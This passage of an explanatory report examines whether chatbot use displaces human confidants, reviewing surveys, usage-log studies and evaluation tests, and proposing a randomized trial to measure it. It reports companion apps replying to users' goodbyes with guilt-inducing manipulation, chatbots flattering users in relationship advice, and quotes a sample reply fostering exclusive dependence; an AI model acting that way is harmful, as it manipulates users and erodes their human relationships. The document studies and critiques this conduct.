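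Spending less time with people in person accounts for roughly 30% of the small link between involvement with chatbots and lower well-being, so calling it the main explanation is too strong. People who were one standard deviation more involved with chatbots spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person, and each standard deviation of time in person was associated with about 0.14 SD more well-being. Multiplying the two gives 0.02 SD of lower well-being through time in person. The rest of the link was larger, at 0.06 SD, but not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

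The year between surveys also doesn't fully settle cause and effect. The researchers asked about time spent with people in person only at the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatting came before the loss of company. A man whose closest friend moved away in the spring might see fewer people, feel worse and start chatting more, and his answers would still fit their model.

Use at the first survey was not directly linked to well-being a year later (−0.03, p = 0.51). People who were heavy users at the start tended to remain heavy users, and their use at the second survey was associated with lower well-being. As a check, Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much people had used chatbots at points between the surveys. The link was strongest for estimates closest to the second survey and weakened for those closer to the first. This could mean that the effects of chatting wear off quickly,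 but one would expect the same pattern if people turn to chatbots when they feel bad.

Even if chatting with an AI does reduce the time people spend together in person, they may not confide in each other any less. Ruth's choir would count in full under the survey's question, but the retired man's Sunday phone call to his brother would not.

### Who drops out

Of the 1,182 Character.AI users, 63% did not take the second survey, mostly because they were no longer active on the website where they had been recruited. Compared with those who dropped out, those who returned had been less happy at the first survey, used chatbots less intensely and were more likely to be single.

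Average well-being can appear to decline when happier people drop out of a study. Among Character.AI users surveyed a year apart, average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 to 4.41 out of 7, and the average rating for belonging in one's community fell from 4.50 to 3.82. But the first averages include the happier people who later dropped out, so part of the fall would have appeared even if nobody's life had changed.

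Zhang and colleagues compare people while allowing for their well-being at the first survey, rather than relying on these averages. They also use a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return, based on what was known about them at the start, and adjusts the results accordingly. It works less well when people leave for reasons that nobody recorded. For example, a woman might get used to talking about herself with a chatbot, make two good friends, and then lose interest in both the chatbot and paid surveys. The survey would make chatbots look worse than they are if many users like her left, and better than they are if people in crisis were more likely to leave.

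Folk and Dunn had the same difficulty, though less severely. Of their 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys and another 466 completed three.

Some people also stop using chatbots. Of the 439 Character.AI users who returned for the follow-up survey, 108 had stopped. Zhang and colleagues kept them in the analysis and counted their use as zero, but a one-off survey of current users would have missed them. Such surveys can make chatbots look more helpful than they are, since people who get nothing out of a chatbot have little reason to keep using it.

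### Users who seem to benefit

Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) report the most favourable recent survey in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*. They questioned 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, 39% of whom used AI for companionship. On the three-item UCLA loneliness scale, which runs from 3 to 9, these users scored about 1.2 points lower than non-users with similar health, households and social networks.

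The difference was larger among people with weaker networks. At the lower quartile of the Lubben scale, users scored 1.6 points lower than non-users, compared with 0.7 points at the upper quartile. The people with the least human support seemed to gain most, which is the opposite of what the inequality argument predicts. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a similar finding from a large survey of Japanese adults, in which AI companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among the very lonely.

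The Guangzhou result probably overstates the chatbot's effect on loneliness. The 1.2-point gap is about 20% of the scale's range. In the first experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, which used the same three questions, loneliness fell by about 7% of the range immediately after a chat. A lasting benefit nearly three times as large would be surprising. More probably, older people who try a new technology for company already differ from those who don't, perhaps in confidence or curiosity, in ways that the adjustments missed. Well-connected people are also less lonely to begin with, which would shrink the gap among them whatever the chatbot did.

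Neither scale shows whether the chatbot replaced a confidant. All three UCLA questions are about company, and the full Lubben scale, which Chen and colleagues used, mixes questions about contacts with questions about confidants. People with "weaker networks" could therefore be like the man in the new city, or like someone who has many relatives but nobody to confide in.

Among people who used AI for company, those who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier. Signs of dependence included being upset when the system was unavailable and finding it hard to limit conversations. Each extra point of dependence went with 0.75 more points of loneliness, even among people who chatted equally often. This suggests that how often someone chats is a poor warning sign on its own. However, loneliness may have caused the dependence.

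Dependence and loneliness don't always go together. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) cites an earlier study that sorted companion users into seven groups, including one called "Fulfilled Dependent". Sahandi and Banks divided 467 British and American adults who used AI socially into five groups, based on how useful, enriching and close they found it. The groups ranged from the 8% who treated it almost entirely as a tool to the 6.5% who felt closely bonded to it.

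The bonded group was the least lonely, averaging 2.6 on a seven-point scale, while the tool users averaged 4.1. The bonded group had only about 30 people, so these averages are uncertain. All five groups were current users, which excluded anyone who had formed a close bond and then quit in disappointment.

Which group people belonged to accounted for 34% of the variation in how far they felt AI had met their need for closeness and care, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. The two figures differ partly because people who feel close to a chatbot will say that talking to it makes them feel close and cared for, whereas the loneliness questions did not mention AI. Even so, a company that asked its users only whether the chatbot made them feel connected would learn very little about how lonely they were.

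No group was convinced that the AI could feel. Even the bonded users averaged just under the midpoint on questions about whether it had experiences such as joy or fear. People evidently don't need to believe that an AI has feelings to become attached to it. They rarely report in these surveys whether they still want to confide in a person as well.

### Why people tell a chatbot

*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions about using chatbots for emotional support. These accounts are in people's own words, but they come only from those who chose to write them. People said they liked being able to talk anonymously at any hour, without being judged or burdening anyone. Some used chatbots to work through their feelings or rehearse difficult conversations with other people, and some used them in place of friends, therapists or religious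 communities. People also worried about becoming dependent and about chatbots endorsing false beliefs.

These reasons imply different things about whether a person has a confidant. A man who chats at 3 a.m. because his wife is asleep has one, and can talk to her in the morning. A woman who is afraid of being judged may have nobody she can tell. It is harder to tell whether someone who doesn't want to be a burden has a confidant. Ruth's sister might be willing to listen, and Ruth may be treating her as unavailable out of kindness. If so, the chatbot makes it easier for Ruth to keep her troubles from her sister without finding out that her sister would rather have known.

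Huang and colleagues found that other Reddit members responded to posts about confiding in a chatbot, sometimes with encouragement and sometimes with criticism, so posting could become a way of confiding in people. Such a study won't include people who confide only in a chatbot and never mention it to anyone.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that people often start getting emotional support from AI without intending to, while using it for practical tasks, much as colleagues become friends by working together. In one of their examples, a patient asks for help preparing questions for a doctor and ends up revealing how anxious they are. Ruth might easily begin this way. The Character.AI surveys are consistent with this idea. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used chatbots intensely at the first survey used them more for companionship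 a year later and disclosed more to them, even after accounting for how much they had done both at the start.

Shi and colleagues also report a result from the trial by Fang and colleagues. After 28 days of personal conversations with ChatGPT, people's preference for discussing personal issues with a human had fallen by about 10%, while it hardly changed among those who had discussed impersonal topics. The result measures only stated preference, and people who would rather talk to a chatbot may still confide in friends and family.

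Practising with a chatbot can also make it easier to talk to people. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Dunn and colleagues in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who practised the conversation with AI were more likely to have it than those who used AI for something unrelated. Dunn thinks the practice helped mainly by letting people work out how to begin.

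## Usage logs and tests of chatbot behaviour

A company that runs a chatbot can study its users through its logs, which record when each person opened the app, how many messages they sent, how long they stayed and whether they came back the next day. It can also use software to sort the conversations by topic and look for signs that someone is becoming attached to the chatbot. Logs don't rely on people's memories, and they include users who would never fill in a questionnaire. But they don't record what users do outside the app, including whether they confide in other people.

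### Two people with the same log

Two people might use the same app from nine until half past ten every evening, mostly to talk about work and family. One is a man who has moved to a new city and used to spend his evenings watching television alone. The other is a woman who used to phone her brother at nine. The company's records could be identical for both, even though the app compensates for the man's lack of contact and displaces the woman's calls to her brother.

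| What the company sees | What it means for the man | What it means for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Ninety minutes of chat a night | Less television | No more calls to her brother |
| A return visit every day | He has nobody else to talk to | She has stopped trying anyone else |
| Increasingly personal topics | He is saying things he used to keep to himself | She is saying things she used to tell her brother |
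| Calling the chatbot a friend | He has no friends nearby | The chatbot has taken her brother's place |

Changes in their use wouldn't settle the matter, because the records begin on the day each of them signed up and the phone calls came before that. A fall in use is just as ambiguous, since the man might have made a friend, lost interest or switched to a competitor's chatbot.

The text of the conversations sometimes shows that a user has a confidant. If Ruth writes "I told my sister last night", the company has good evidence that she has one. But people have little reason to tell a chatbot whom they confide in, and the retired man who tells his brother everything won't mention him while asking about tomato plants. Ruth might also mention her choir, her colleagues and her cousins in a single evening, and counting those names would make her seem well supported even if she confided in none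 of them.

### Signs of attachment in ChatGPT conversations

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used 25 automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional content. Each classifier used a language model to answer a question. Five questions were broad, such as whether a conversation suggested loneliness or dependence on the chatbot. A yes to a broad question led to related, narrower ones, such as whether the user expressed affection or the chatbot used a pet name. The researchers kept only the answers, and nobody read the conversations.

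They concentrated on ChatGPT's voice mode, which they expected to encourage emotional use. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day. Power users triggered every classifier more often, in some cases more than twice as often, but emotional use was rare even among them. In a group of about 6,000 who spoke mostly English, most people triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations. A typical classifier was triggered regularly only by the top tenth, and by a few people in more than half of their conversations. Heavy use is therefore a poor guide to whether someone uses a chatbot for emotional support.

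Among the roughly 400 users who also answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often, so the classifiers do reflect how users see the chatbot. But someone can consider a chatbot a friend and still have a human confidant.

Phang and colleagues also followed power users over time. Signs of emotional use stayed level or declined for most of them and increased for a minority. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot's behaviour or events in people's lives had caused the increases.

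The four-week trial that Fang and colleagues ran with OpenAI collected both questionnaires and conversations from the same 981 people, so it can be used to test how much researchers can learn from a log. Participants who were lonelier at the start showed more emotional signs in their chats. The questionnaires also included the Lubben scale, which has two questions about private matters. Researchers could use those answers to check whether people with no confidant chat in a recognizably different way. The test would be weak, because if 4% of participants had no confidant, as in the American survey, the group would include only about 40 people.

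### Purpose and minutes

What people use a chatbot for may be a better warning sign than how often they use it. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 American adults a year after asking them why they used AI. They measured problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of life. People who had wanted social contact from AI reported more problematic use a year later. Using AI to manage feelings and overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of this link, while frequency of use accounted for 22%. (The two figures come from separate models, so they need not add up to 100%.)

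The 77% is probably too high because the questions about problematic use partly concern turning to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness, which overlaps with using it to manage feelings. Suh and colleagues also asked about purpose and problems in the same survey, so they can't show which came first. Serious problems were rare, and only seven people scored above the midpoint of the scale. Still, a company that sends warnings only to its heaviest users will probably miss some people who need them and bother many who don't.

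Looking only at romantic use would also miss some of the people affected. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 248,830 Reddit posts about AI companions and sorted the chatbots by the role they played. People who described a romantic partner often wrote about changes in mood and strong attachment. But disruption to daily life, including damage to human relationships, came up more often when the chatbot acted as a coach (25%) or a guardian (19%). The researchers inferred all this from what people chose to post, so the percentages don't apply to users in general. They do suggest that a chatbot can crowd out other people even when it isn't acting as a romantic partner.

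### A small share of a very large number

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) introduced a measure of "emotional reliance", which covers people who show potential signs of exclusive attachment to the chatbot "at the expense of real-world relationships, their well-being, or obligations". OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the technology newsletter Platformer put the number of people at 1.2 million.

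The definition of emotional reliance includes displacement of the user's other relationships, but a conversation can show attachment much more clearly than displacement. For example, a user who tells a chatbot "I love talking to you" may still spend time with friends.

Rare conditions are also hard to count, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 in every million users are reliant on the chatbot and a detector finds 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the other users, that adds 999 people, so more than half of those it flags are mistakes. The company would report a rate of 0.19% when the true rate was 0.10%. A small change in the detector could therefore move the published figure a lot.

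Even a perfect count of attached users would be a poor measure of emotional isolation. If 4% of ChatGPT's users had no confidant, they would outnumber the users flagged by OpenAI's measure by about 27 to 1. Most users without a confidant would probably look like anyone else asking for help with an everyday task, such as a spreadsheet.

### Support and companionship on Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) analysed about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025. It classed 2.9% as "affective", meaning that someone turned to Claude for emotional or psychological needs, such as relationship advice, coaching, counselling or company. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Anthropic doesn't build Claude as a companion, and the share is far higher on a service such as Character.AI.

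Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) defines companionship conversations as those in which the user seeks friendship, social support, relief from loneliness or an emotional connection from Claude or a character it plays. A language model classified the conversations using definitions like this one. When three people labelled 100 conversations by hand, they agreed with the model about the type of conversation 84% of the time. That is good enough for a broad estimate, but it leaves plenty of room for error in a category that covers fewer than one conversation in 200.

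As a check, Anthropic had a model judge separately which conversations were emotionally significant, and 14% of those fell outside every affective category. Many were requests for medical information. If Ruth spent her hour asking how often a lump turns out to be cancer, the analysis could have filed the conversation under health and not counted it as affective, even though she had just told Claude something she had told nobody else.

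People's messages tended to be slightly more positive at the end of a conversation than at the beginning. This resembles the brief relief in the 15-minute experiments, but it is weaker evidence because there was no comparison group. As Anthropic points out, people also tend to describe a problem first and then discuss it more calmly, so the tone could improve even if they felt no better.

The study's sample contained at most 1.15 conversations per user on average in each affective category, so a few heavy users could not have produced the results. But with so few conversations per user, the analysis can't show whether someone gradually started telling Claude things they used to tell a friend. The study found that some long coaching and counselling conversations turned into companionship, which fits Shi and colleagues' argument that people often drift into emotional use.

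A newer analysis, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), is slightly more relevant to confidants. It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. About 6% of users in the sample asked what they should do in their own lives, most often about health or careers. The new category includes questions about debt and job offers, so the figure doesn't mean that emotional use had doubled since 2025.

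Of the people seeking guidance, 22% mentioned that they had also looked for support elsewhere. The other 78% may have had as much support and not mentioned it. The 22% also includes people who had consulted professionals or websites, so it isn't a count of people with confidants. Whether a chatbot displaces confiding depends on whom people would have asked if they had not asked Claude. Anthropic says that this can't be determined from transcripts and suggests interviewing people afterwards.

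The same analysis showed how a chatbot could harm a friendship without taking up much time. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations overall but in 25% of those about relationships, for example by agreeing that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. If Ruth complained that her sister never listens, a reply that took Ruth's side could make her less likely to phone her sister. Anthropic used these findings in training, and its next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often in relationship conversations. The company can't say how much of the improvement came from that training.

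### What happens when a user says goodbye

Companies can also design their apps to increase the time users spend on them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. Across three sets of conversations, the share containing a phrase such as "goodbye" or "gtg" ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%. The share rose with the length of the conversation and passed half in some of the longest.

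The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said it was leaving. Of the replies to 1,200 goodbyes, 37% used one of six manipulative tactics. Some tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), while others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie the chatbot had just taken. These tactics don't depend on a long relationship, since they appeared after only four exchanges.

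Multiplying the two results gives a rough estimate of how often users encounter manipulation when they say goodbye. If 12% of conversations include a goodbye and chatbots respond to 37% of goodbyes with manipulation, about 4% of conversations are affected. If a devoted user says goodbye in half of their conversations, the figure is about 18%. The estimate is rough because the two results come mostly from different apps, but the people who talk to a companion most are probably the most exposed.

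In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies increased people's activity after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. Most people do very little after saying goodbye, so an increase this large can amount to staying for 70 seconds instead of five. De Freitas and colleagues attributed the effect to curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. Some people evidently kept typing because they resented being told not to go, and in a usage log those minutes would look the same as minutes of pleasant conversation.

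People who encountered these tactics also felt more manipulated and were more inclined to stop using the app and criticize it to others, especially when the chatbot's language was needy or coercive. Users can therefore stay longer in a session but return less often, and a team that measured only session length would count the tactic as a success.

The experiments did not follow people's relationships, so they don't show that manipulative goodbyes reduce human contact. They could, though. For example, if Ruth types that she is going to ring her sister and the chatbot replies that it has something to tell her first, she may still be typing when her sister goes to bed. This would hardly matter once, but it could if the chatbot did it every night.

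### Scoring the replies

A company can also test a chatbot's replies before releasing it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test of emotional reliance built from difficult conversations that earlier models had handled badly. A language model checks whether each reply breaks OpenAI's policy on unhealthy dependence or attachment. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 passed 50.7% of the time, and the October version passed 97.6%.

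The improvement is probably real, though the test overstates it. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models found hard, so a new model with different weaknesses would score better even if it were no better overall. OpenAI also estimated that unsatisfactory replies in recent real conversations had fallen by about 80%. This estimate is more persuasive because nobody had selected those conversations for difficulty.

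Experts disagree about what makes a good reply. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI on emotional reliance and other mental health topics agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 97.6% is therefore best read as agreement with one company's rules, as applied by its own grader, and other clinicians might have written different rules.

Newer tests use software to simulate a user who responds to what the chatbot says. This can reveal problems that build up over a long conversation, such as a chatbot that at first encourages the user to see friends but later agrees that friends are a disappointment. The score is the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with the policy. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on models released in August, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.961 on emotional reliance, compared with 0.989 for the model it replaced.

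OpenAI calls the two results largely comparable, and the difference was not statistically significant. But scores close to 1 can make a change look smaller than it is. The share of messages that broke the policy rose from 1.1% to 3.9%. In conversations with 50 replies, that would be an average of about two violations per conversation, up from about one in every two conversations. The test conversations were deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would see far fewer violations. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the next model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same kind of test.

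### One message and two replies

Suppose Ruth types, "You're the only one I can talk to." A chatbot could reply, "I'm so glad you have me. I'll always be here, and I'll never judge you the way they would." Ruth might like this very much, but the reply accepts that she can't talk to anyone else, criticizes people who haven't had a chance to respond, and makes a promise that depends on the company staying in business. It would probably fail OpenAI's test, since the company says its models should not encourage exclusive relationships or dependence.

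Another chatbot could reply, "I'm glad you told me, because that's a lot to carry alone. Is there nobody, or is there someone you can't face telling yet?" If Ruth mentions her sister, the chatbot could help her work out how to begin the call. This reply would probably pass. It resembles a sample that OpenAI published, in which ChatGPT tells a user who prefers AI to people that "I'm here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them" and then asks why talking to it feels easier.

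A curt reply telling Ruth to speak to a friend or a therapist might also pass, because it doesn't encourage attachment. But she has just admitted something difficult, and she could easily take such a reply as a rejection. A test that checks only for forbidden behaviour can't distinguish this reply from the more helpful one.

The better reply could still lead to a worse result. Ruth might feel so well understood that she no longer wants to phone anyone, whereas she might find the flattering reply creepy and turn to her sister instead. The man in the new city has nobody, and being asked about it every evening might only make him feel worse. The right reply depends on whether the user has a potential confidant, which the chatbot usually doesn't know.

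There is already evidence that better-rated replies don't always help more. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, the chatbot Sam's transcripts were graded higher than the human partners', but the human partners did more to relieve loneliness.

Tests with simulated users can't show whether someone contacts a friend or relative after the chat, because a simulated user has no relationships outside it. Dunn's experiment on difficult conversations came closer to testing this by measuring whether people went on to have the conversation they had practised.

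## How a developer could measure the difference

A developer could ask users about their contact with other people, such as whether they phone a sister, because usage logs and simulated conversations can't show this. It could survey users when they join, give a new feature to some of them at random, and ask everyone the same questions again over the following year. Software companies already test features on random groups of users, though they often judge the result by how much people use the product. This test would also measure whether users still confide in other people.

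### Five questions at sign-up

The first survey should be optional and take no more than a minute or two. Five questions are enough.

1. How many people do you see, call or exchange messages with at least once a month?
2. How many people could you tell about something private or troubling? Count only human beings, including relatives, colleagues and professionals such as a priest or a therapist.
3. In the last 30 days, how many times did you tell a person something private or troubling?
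4. In the last 30 days, how many times did you tell a chatbot or another AI something private or troubling?
5. Is there anyone you might tell, if you could find a way to begin?

The first two answers place each user in one of the four positions. Anyone who answers zero to the second question has no confidant. The line between few and many contacts is arbitrary, so the developer should choose it before seeing any results and keep the original numbers.

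The survey needs both the second question, about people the user *could* tell, and the third, about people the user *did* tell, because population surveys get very different answers to the two. Some users will have had nothing to confide that month, but random assignment should spread them about evenly between the groups, so they make the comparison less precise without biasing it. The survey should also define a "time" as one conversation with one person. Otherwise, a user might count forty texts to a sister in one evening as forty times.

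The fifth question separates Ruth from the man in the new city. Neither has a confidant, but Ruth has a sister she might confide in and he has nobody, so the same feature could help one and hurt the other.

The second question specifies human beings because some users would otherwise count their chatbots, which could bias the comparison as well as add noise. Suppose that 10% of users in each group have no human confidant, and that a new feature makes the chatbot so attentive that a quarter of those users in the group with the feature now say they have someone to confide in. The reported share without a confidant would fall to 7.5% in that group, and the feature would appear to help users find confidants even though no one had gained a human one.

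### Random groups and a year of follow-up

After the sign-up survey, the developer's software randomly assigns each volunteer to get a feature or continue without it. The analysis should then compare the two groups as assigned, whether or not people used the feature. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), the plan for the French trial, uses this method. If a developer counted only the people who left a feature switched on, it would be studying those who liked it, and they may have been lonelier to begin with.

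The same questions should go to every group after one, three and twelve months.

| Outcome | What to ask | Why it is worth asking |
|---|---|---|
| Human confidants | The second sign-up question again | It shows whether users have gained or lost someone to tell |
| Confiding in people | The third sign-up question again | It can change before anyone loses a confidant altogether |
| Emotional loneliness | Whether users feel close to anyone and have someone to turn to | More confiding is a doubtful gain if people feel no closer to anyone |
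| In-person contact | On how many of the last seven days they spent time face to face with a friend or relative | Contacts matter for health, and some of them become confidants |

The developer should report answers to individual items on emotional loneliness, because the labels on existing scales are unreliable. It should also repeat the question about confiding in AI, which is needed to work out how much displacement has occurred.

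The one-month results could be compared with those of existing trials, but a month is too short for most people to make a friend they can confide in. A company is unlikely to wait a year before releasing a feature. It could decide after three months, keep a group without the feature for the full year, and withdraw the feature if the later results were bad.

Survey questions about confidants might themselves prompt people to phone a friend. This should affect all the groups, but it could hide part of a feature's effect if the feature also encourages people to contact friends. To check, the developer could wait until the twelfth month to survey some users, then compare their answers with those of users who had answered earlier surveys.

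The developer should keep surveying people who stop using the app, by email or text message, and keep paying them the same amount for answering. This requires asking at the start for permission to contact them. Someone who quit might have found a confidant or become too miserable to open the app, and a survey inside the app would miss both.

Some people will still not reply. Suppose that 77% of the comparison group answer the final survey but only 70% of those with the feature do. Fréget and colleagues planned to handle such a gap with a method called Lee bounds. The analyst removes the one in eleven comparison-group respondents who confide most, which lowers that group's response rate to 70%, and calculates the feature's effect. She then restores them, removes the one in eleven who confide least, and calculates the effect again. Apart from chance, the effect on people who would have answered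 with or without the feature should lie between the two results, as long as the feature made nobody more likely to answer. In a pilot with 1,000 people, Fréget and colleagues found no sign that being asked to talk to AI affected who completed the second survey.

This design shows the effect of a feature, not of the chatbot as a whole, which would take a withdrawal experiment.

### The displacement ratio

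If a feature leads people to confide in AI more and in other people less, it helps to know how much human confiding they lose for each extra time they confide in AI. This is the displacement ratio:

displacement ratio = (human confiding without the feature − human confiding with it) ÷ (AI confiding with it − AI confiding without it)

A ratio of 0 means the extra AI confiding does not reduce human confiding. A ratio of 1 means people confide in another person once less for every extra time they confide in AI. If AI confiding goes up and the ratio is negative, the feature has increased both kinds, perhaps because people rehearse with the chatbot and then speak to someone.

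In this invented case, a company is considering two chatbot features. Feature A sends unprompted check-ins, such as a 9 p.m. message asking how the day went. Feature B helps the user contact a friend, for instance by suggesting an opening line for a difficult phone call. After three months, the averages are as follows.

| | Neither feature | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of use per day | 20 | 25 | 19 |
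| Times confided in AI, last 30 days | 5.0 | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| Times confided in a person, last 30 days | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.4 |

Feature A increases minutes by 25% and AI confiding by 3.0 times a month, but reduces human confiding by 0.5. Its displacement ratio is 0.5 ÷ 3.0, or about 0.17. Feature B reduces minutes by 5% and increases human confiding by 0.4. A company would release A if it judged by minutes and B if it judged by human confiding.

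Feature A's users confide more in total, 11.5 times a month instead of 9.0. They lose one conversation with a person for every six they gain with the chatbot, so A helps them overall if confiding in a chatbot is worth more than a sixth as much as confiding in a person. That may be true for the hour after a chat, but it is much less certain over a month, because the longer trials found no lasting benefit from talking to a chatbot.

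The average also doesn't show how the loss is spread. It would fall from 4.0 to 3.5 if everyone with Feature A confided in people slightly less often, or if one user in eight stopped confiding in anyone and nobody else changed. The second case is far worse, and the developer can detect it only by also reporting how many users have no confidant and how many told nobody anything.

The ratio is misleading for Feature B. Its users confide in AI 0.2 fewer times and in people 0.4 more times, so the formula gives −0.4 ÷ −0.2 = 2.0. That looks like displacement twelve times as bad as Feature A's, even though B is the feature that helped. Developers should therefore calculate the ratio only for features that clearly increase AI confiding, and should always publish the two differences alongside it.

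A sycophantic chatbot can also make people confide less in each other without making them confide more in the chatbot. A study by Stanford computer scientists, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), offers some evidence for this. It found that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a conflict and surer that they had been right. If an update made a chatbot more sycophantic, human confiding could fall while AI confiding stayed the same, and the ratio could not be calculated because it would require dividing by zero.

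Even when the ratio is valid, it doesn't prove that confiding in AI caused the loss. The nine o'clock message might interrupt people at the hour they used to phone someone.

### How many users the test needs

A test needs enough people to distinguish a real effect from chance. By convention, researchers use a two-sided test at the 5% level and want an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. These two choices give the values 1.960 and 0.842 in the sample size formulas. Their sum is 2.802, and the square of that sum is 7.85.

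For an average, such as the number of times people confide in someone, the number needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × 7.85 ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. For an effect of 0.10 SD, this gives 15.70 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group. The French plan provides a check on the formula. With 4,000 people per group, the smallest effect it can reliably detect is 2.802 × √(2 ÷ 4,000), or 0.063 SD, and Fréget and colleagues give 0.06.

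For a share, such as the proportion of users with no confidant, the formula is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares in the two groups. To detect a rise from 10% to 11.5%, a developer needs 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.1018) ÷ 0.000225, or about 6,700 people per group. The number is so much larger because most users have a confidant both before and after, and only the few who change reveal anything.

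If the number of times people confide in someone has a standard deviation of 5, Feature A's loss of 0.5 is 0.10 SD, and 1,570 people per group would be enough to detect it. The estimate would still be rough, with a 95% confidence interval for the loss from about 0.15 to 0.85. Even if the increase in AI confiding were known exactly, the displacement ratio could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.28. Detecting Feature B's gain of 0.4, or 0.08 SD, would take about 2,450 people per group. With 1,570, the company would have roughly a 60% chance of detecting it and might drop a useful feature because the test was too small.

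The 10% is only a starting assumption. The best recent estimate is that 4% of American adults have no confidant. If the same were true of an app's users, the same proportional rise would be from 4% to 4.6%, and detecting it would take about 17,900 people per group. A company should therefore use its sign-up survey to measure the real share before deciding how many people to recruit.

These figures are for people who answer the follow-up survey. If 40% don't, the developer has to start with about 2,600 people per group to test for a change in the average, and 11,200 to test for a change in the share. Three groups of 11,200 make 33,600 people, or about one in 300 users of an app with ten million. A start-up with 20,000 users could not test for a change in the share alone, but it could test for a change in the average or pool its results with other companies trying a similar feature.

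Adjusting for the sign-up answers, as the French plan did, makes the estimates more precise, because someone who confided often before the test will probably do so afterwards. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.5, the developer needs a quarter fewer people to estimate the average effect with the same precision.

Studying users who have no confidant takes far more recruits. If they make up 10% of volunteers, a developer would need 15,700 volunteers per group to find 1,570 of them. The developer could recruit fewer people by using the sign-up survey to invite everyone without a confidant and only some of the rest.

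Measuring four outcomes on three dates for two features gives 24 comparisons. If neither feature had any effect, about one of the 24 would look significant by chance. Fréget and colleagues sorted their outcomes into three families and planned to use the Romano–Wolf correction, which requires stronger evidence when a family contains more tests. A company could also name one main outcome in advance. The number of times people confided in someone, measured after three months, is a sensible choice because it can be studied with fewer people than the share with no confidant, and the result would arrive soon enough to affect a decision.

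### Who could get hold of the answers

A list of people who have nobody to confide in would be valuable to advertisers, fraudsters and the company itself. A promise to protect the list may not be enough, since the company might not survive. Character.AI is selling its platform through a bankruptcy court. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026) describes the objections a group of US states raised before the auction. The sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and the states said the buyer would have no duty to delete a user's data on request.

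The company disputes part of this. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it says that the winning bidder will keep the service running, that users will still be able to reach their chats, which move with the platform, and that no data from users under 18 will be transferred. The court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8. Even if the buyer behaves impeccably, a different company will hold what users confided to Character.ai.

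A developer can reduce the risk by collecting very little. The five questions don't require anyone's name or any account of what was said, and the test doesn't require anyone to read a conversation. An outside research group could hold the answers under random codes, delete them on a fixed date, and give the company only averages for each group, so the people who design the product would never learn that Ruth has no confidant.

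The firewall prevents the chatbot from using Ruth's survey answers, even though it could offer more suitable help if it knew she had a sister. It could still ask her whether she has one during the conversation, where she can see why the question matters.

### Whether it is the company's business

A developer can measure how much users confide in other people without pushing them to do it more. Some users will still object that they came for a chatbot and didn't ask the company to improve their friendships, and a person may reasonably prefer to keep a worry from everyone they know. But a developer that adds nightly check-ins is already influencing how people spend their evenings, and measuring the result at least lets it learn what effect the check-ins have.

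Feature B needs more caution. A woman with a violent husband could be in danger if the chatbot encourages her to tell him she is unhappy. A gay teenager may have good reasons for not telling his parents. The feature should be easy to refuse and let the user choose whom to confide in. The follow-up survey should also ask people who told someone whether they were glad they did. An increase from 4.0 to 4.4 would be much less encouraging if people regretted most of the extra conversations.

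The developer could also ask users at sign-up whether they want more people to talk to. If Feature B helps those who say yes and does nothing for those who say no, the developer can offer it to the first group without bothering the second.

### Poor memories and flattering numbers

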